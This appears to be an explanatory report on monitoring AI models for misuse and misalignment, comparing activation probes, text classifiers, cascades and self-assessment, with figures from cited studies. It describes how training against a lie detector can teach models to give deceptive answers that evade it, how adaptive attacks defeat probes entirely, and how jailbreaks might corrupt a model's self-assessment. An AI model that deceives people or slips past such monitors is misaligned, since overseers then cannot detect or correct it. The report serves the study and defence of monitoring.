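A kind of cheating that the probe catches 90% of the time loses 0.8 points on average, so training makes it rarer. A kind that it catches 20% of the time gains 0.6 points on average and becomes more common. Alarms decline in both cases, so the developer can't tell from them whether the model has become more honest or harder to monitor.

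*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) measured this effect with detectors of varying quality. Under GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries out its own answers, the outcome depended heavily on the share of lies the detector caught. When it caught fewer than about 70%, the trained model gave deceptive answers to most questions, and these usually evaded the detector. Under DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, weaker detectors also led to more lying, but the models lied far less than under GRPO. Training against a monitor can therefore produce honesty, but only if the monitor already detects lies well, and a developer may not know how well it does.

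The pressure can also be indirect. Gupta and Jenner point out that a company might retrain its model on problematic cases that a monitor caught during deployment, or prefer the version of a model that sets off fewer alarms. Either practice favours models that the monitor scores as harmless, whether or not they are.

The same concern applies to monitors that read text. OpenAI tries not to put strong training pressure on its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering, because its monitors rely on that reasoning being informative. But it accidentally graded this reasoning in some training runs, and concluded that the effect on monitoring was probably small. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would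 otherwise have caused.

Activation probes may become more important if written reasoning becomes less informative. *astra is hard to monitor* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models and that the company was looking into activation monitoring as an alternative. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that activation probes were the first layer of its internal monitoring by October 2026. Protecting those probes from training pressure then matters as much as protecting the written reasoning.

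Training can also make activations easier to monitor. Bailey and colleagues kept a probe frozen, looked for harmful cases it missed, and trained the model so that the probe scored those cases as harmful again. This rewards the model for making harm visible, whereas an alarm penalty rewards it for a low score. The training raised the time needed for a successful attack from about ten minutes to about ten hours on one graphics processor and reduced the share of harmful answers the attack obtained from 95% to 35%. But the probe's recall under that longer attack was still zero.

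## Do the two kinds of monitor miss different things?

A company can use both monitors. A text classifier may detect an attack that a probe scores as harmless, and a probe may detect a disguised request that the classifier can't decode. Adding a second monitor helps less the more often both miss the same text.

Suppose a probe and a text classifier each miss 10% of harmful texts. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same texts, both miss 10% and the second monitor adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses:

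missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each monitor misses 10% of harmful requests, both miss the same request 1% + 9% × ρ of the time, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, which is much better than either monitor alone but nearly four times the 1% expected if the misses were independent.

### Adding alarms or averaging scores

The simplest way to combine two monitors is to flag a text whenever either one does. But two monitors that each flag 0.1% of harmless texts can together flag up to 0.2%, so a company that wants to stay at 0.1% has to raise both thresholds and give up some recall.

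Averaging the two scores often works better. Suppose each monitor's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless texts and 4 for harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, each monitor alone misses 18% of harmful texts. The table shows how many their average misses at the same false positive rate, depending on how correlated the two monitors' scores are within each group of texts.

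| Correlation between scores | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0 | 0.5% |

A harmless text that happens to get a high score from one monitor usually gets an ordinary score from the other, so averaging the two scores allows a lower threshold. If the scores were uncorrelated, averaging them would miss 0.5% of harmful texts, while flagging every text that either monitor flags would miss about 6% at the same false positive rate.

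### Anthropic's evidence

Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly their monitors ranked about 7,000 exchanges from human testers. They used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two monitors put the exchanges in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The Haiku 4.5 classifier's ranking correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller text classifier's.

The combined scores followed the same pattern. A weighted average of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than any other pair and did much better than either monitor alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only a little, although that pair costs more to run.

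The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to test it, which inflates the results. The effect is probably small for the best pair, because equal weights worked almost as well. The rank correlation is weaker evidence than the combined score because it covers all the exchanges, including those that both monitors easily catch. Two monitors could order the obvious attacks differently and still miss the same few difficult ones.

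It's also unclear whether the probe's errors differed because it read activations. The probe read Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than either text classifier, while the text classifiers were both small and had similar training. A larger text classifier might also have made different errors from the Haiku classifier, but Cunningham and colleagues didn't test such a pair.

### A probe first, then both

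Running a text classifier on every exchange would lose the probe's savings. Anthropic's production system is therefore a cascade, in which the probe reads everything and the Haiku classifier reads only the exchanges whose probe score passes a low threshold. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores before the sigmoid:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives a mildly suspicious score of +1 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.8. The classifier's score outweighs the probe's, and the user doesn't notice.

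In Anthropic's month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Because the classifier clears about 99% of what the probe escalates, the probe can use a much lower threshold than it could if every alarm stopped an answer.

The table compares this system with Anthropic's earlier ones.

| System | Computation, relative to the older pair | High-risk failures per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
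|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0088 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The new system uses about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and about 8 times less than the cascade of two text classifiers. Almost all of its remaining cost comes from the second stage. With the earlier figures of 377,000 operations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small text classifier, a cascade that escalates 5.5% of its tokens needs:

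377,000 + 0.055 × 8 billion ≈ 440 million operations per token

The probe accounts for less than 0.1% of the total cost. Making it ten times larger would barely raise that total, but doubling the share of escalated traffic would nearly double it.

The evidence on computational savings is much stronger than the evidence on robustness. In the live test, testers found one high-risk failure in about 198,000 attempts against the system that uses a probe as its first stage, the lowest rate of the four systems. They found five in 569,000 against the cascade of two text classifiers. If both systems were equally hard to break, the one with the probe would still have at most one of those six failures about half the time. The systems also guarded different models. The test therefore suggests that replacing the first text classifier with a probe saved a great deal of computation without an obvious loss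 of protection.

Kramár and colleagues at Google use two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as harmful if it is above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies only the prompts that score in between, and its classification replaces the probe's.

A cascade of this kind had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. When Flash classified about 8% of prompts, the error was lower than for either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. The upper threshold saves some calls to Flash but prevents Flash from correcting the probe's most confident false alarms. In Anthropic's design, by contrast, the classifier contributes to the final score of everything the probe flags.

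Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

### Misses that the second stage never sees

A cascade gets only part of the benefit of two different monitors. The classifier can correct the probe's false alarms, but it can't correct a miss if the probe never escalates the exchange. If the probe escalates a share e of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches a share c of those, then:

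recall of the cascade = e × c

If a probe escalates only 80% of harmful exchanges to the classifier, the cascade's recall cannot exceed 80%, however good the classifier is. The 1% joint miss rate in the worked example at the start of this section applies only if both monitors read every exchange.

The low threshold reduces this problem, because an attacker has to make the probe's score very low, not just slightly lower. But the text classifier offers no protection against a disguise that achieves this, even if it would have easily detected the disguise had it been run.

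A company can look for such blind spots by sending the classifier a random sample of the traffic that the probe didn't escalate. In the example of a million exchanges, the probe doesn't escalate 945,000. Suppose 20 of these are harmful. A 1% sample adds 9,450 exchanges to the classifier's workload, an increase of about 17%, and has an 18% chance of including any of the 20. Sampling is therefore a poor way to stop individual attacks. It works much better against repeated use of one blind spot, since a disguise that gets past the probe 2,000 times should appear in the sample about 20 times.

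If the classifier finds no harmful exchange among the 9,450, the company can be 95% confident that the 945,000 contain fewer than about 300 harmful exchanges that the classifier would recognise. This check can't detect harm that both monitors miss, so a stronger model or a person should review some of the sample.

### An attack on seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed provide the strongest evidence against the hope that a probe will catch what a text classifier misses. They added seven safeguards to Vicuna 7B, an open chat model from 2023. These included a linear probe on a middle layer, another on an early layer, and an 8-billion-parameter text classifier that checked both prompts and responses. They set the probes' thresholds to flag about 1% of a collection of general instructions.

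The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts. An automated search then altered the prompts to get past each safeguard, in three independent runs over the 100 requests. The probe blocked none of the 300 altered prompts. The table shows how often this search and a second one that used a different method got a harmful answer past each monitor.

| Monitor | First search | Second search |
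|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Text classifier | 3% | 19% |

Against the first search, the text classifier blocked 786 of a shared set of 800 altered prompts and the probe blocked 30, so the probe could have caught at most 14 that the classifier missed. Yet when the researchers attacked the two monitors separately, the correlation between the successful attacks was only 0.06. A correlation that low is almost ideal for a pair of monitors, but it is useful only if both catch a reasonable share of attacks.

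The classifier's lead disappeared in the second search, which had about a thirtieth of the first's budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of these attempts failed against the classifier, but 78% failed with no monitor at all. The comparison slightly understates the classifier's contribution, because the researchers searched more for attacks on guarded models. Even so, a reader who saw only the first column would badly overestimate that contribution.

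The test put the probe at a disadvantage because the first search could check every candidate prompt against it, but used the slower text classifier only in occasional rounds. Users of a chat service can't get that many results from a hidden probe. The study also used simple probes on two older models, each with 7 billion parameters, and each safeguard blocked prompts based on its own score instead of an average of the safeguards' scores. The study shows that this kind of probe can fail completely under adaptive attack, but it doesn't predict how often Anthropic's would.

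On the second model, Llama 2, the probe blocked 48 of 100 altered prompts in one run, an apparent improvement. But the unguarded model had given a harmful answer to only one of those 48 requests. Most of the attacks the probe blocked would have failed anyway, so it prevented very little harm.

Two safeguards can fail on the same requests without sharing a weakness, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Two independent runs of the first search on Vicuna, with no safeguard, succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that level, so the researchers couldn't attribute the shared failures to the way any two safeguards work.

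Anthropic's rank correlations have no such baseline. Some exchanges are more blatantly harmful than others, which makes any two monitors rank them similarly. This affects both pairs, so the lower correlation between the probe and the classifier is still informative.

Testing the safeguards separately also made the combined system look better than it was. Based on separate tests, the six safeguards other than the text classifier were predicted to let through 47% of attacks together, but 57% succeeded when the researchers attacked all six at once. All seven safeguards together refused 83% of harmless prompts on sensitive topics, when the prediction was 60%. Two of the safeguards changed the prompt or the way the model answered it, so they could interfere with the others more than a probe and a text classifier would. The result is still a good reason to attack a cascade as a whole before trusting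 it.

### Monitoring in late 2026

The internal monitoring that OpenAI described in October 2026 is a longer cascade. After the activation probes, a model reviews the case, an agent investigates it, a further automated investigation follows, and finally a human responds. OpenAI uses this system to look for misaligned behaviour by its own models rather than disguised requests by users. It tests the monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has people try to defeat them, and audits current traffic.

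Anthropic has added a method, self-assessment, that doesn't fit neatly into either category. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes following each of Claude's responses with a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and then gives a one-sentence explanation.

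Self-assessment gives a verdict in words, as a text classifier does. It also reuses processing that the guarded model has already done, as a probe does, because the server still stores the conversation in processed form. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) that an assessment takes about 10 tokens and adds less than 2% to the computation. A separate model that rereads the conversation along with a long policy can use almost a quarter of a system's computing power.

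Self-assessment also avoids the problem of a classifier that understands less than the model it guards, because the model that understood the disguise well enough to answer also makes the assessment. According to 凤凰网, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest of four models to 96% for the largest. Leaving cyberattacks or fraud out of the training examples hardly reduced detection of those harms.

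On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. These figures measure agreement between the two monitors, so they don't count disguised requests that both miss. Live use provides better evidence that the errors differ. Since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified. 凤凰网 reports that in one case self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer.

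The obvious weakness of self-assessment is that it isn't independent of the model it checks. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small moderation model is at least isolated from the prompt that led the main model to cooperate. In self-assessment, the same model judges the exchange immediately afterwards, with the attacker's text still in its context. A jailbreak that changes how the model interprets the request may also change its assessment.

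Self-assessment performed poorly when used for live blocking, lowering attack success only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this to attackers being able to see which attempts are blocked and keep trying variations. That is plausible, but the figures would be similar if some jailbreaks also corrupted the self-assessment.

Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background and groups the flags by organisation each night. Grouping also makes a 1% false positive rate more tolerable. A customer with 20 harmless conversations in a day has about a one in a thousand chance of three or more false flags if the errors are independent. They may not be, since a security researcher who asks similar questions all day could trigger the same mistake every time.

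### Scores and thresholds that move

All these systems depend on scores staying comparable from one day to the next. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, studied one reason scores might shift. A server processes several requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Both this order and the number format affect rounding, so the same prompt can produce slightly different activations on a busy server and a quiet one.

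Khatri trained 768 probes on three open models and ran them with different batch sizes and number formats. Only 0.076% of verdicts on prompts changed. Up to 2.8% changed while the models were generating text, mostly because the runs produced different text. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size made the text diverge by the 20th token in a quarter of the examples. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged and in at most 0.15% where it hadn't.

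A text classifier that reads the response would be given the same varying text, so most of this instability isn't particular to probes. The usual measures barely showed the changes because they went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Khatri's probes classified film reviews and spam, and their error rates may not apply to a safety monitor with a strict threshold. Still, a request near the threshold could be missed on one attempt and flagged on the next, which helps people who keep trying.

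Changes in traffic are a bigger problem than rounding. In Gao's tests on AI agents, thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe, set to flag about 1% of general instructions, flagged 26% of harmless prompts on sensitive topics.

Gao also calculates how many harmless examples a developer needs before setting a threshold at all. The most cautious choice is to place it at the highest score among m independent harmless cases. This is too low if all m cases happen to fall below the score that 5% of harmless cases exceed, which has a probability of 0.95^m. To keep that probability under 5%, the developer needs 59 cases. More generally, for a target false positive rate α and a tolerated risk δ of setting the threshold too low:

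m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

For a false positive rate of 0.1%, the same confidence requires 2,995 independent harmless cases. Repeated attempts at one task don't count as independent. One of Gao's datasets had 23 independent cases, too few to set a threshold even for a 10% false positive rate.

A company with millions of conversations can easily collect enough examples, but the guarantee holds only while new traffic resembles them. If the probe's scores drift upward, the cascade mainly becomes more expensive to run, because the classifier clears most of the extra cases. If the scores drift downward, harmful exchanges stop reaching the classifier, and no user complains. The only early warning may be a fall in the share of traffic escalated, say from 5.5% to 3%.
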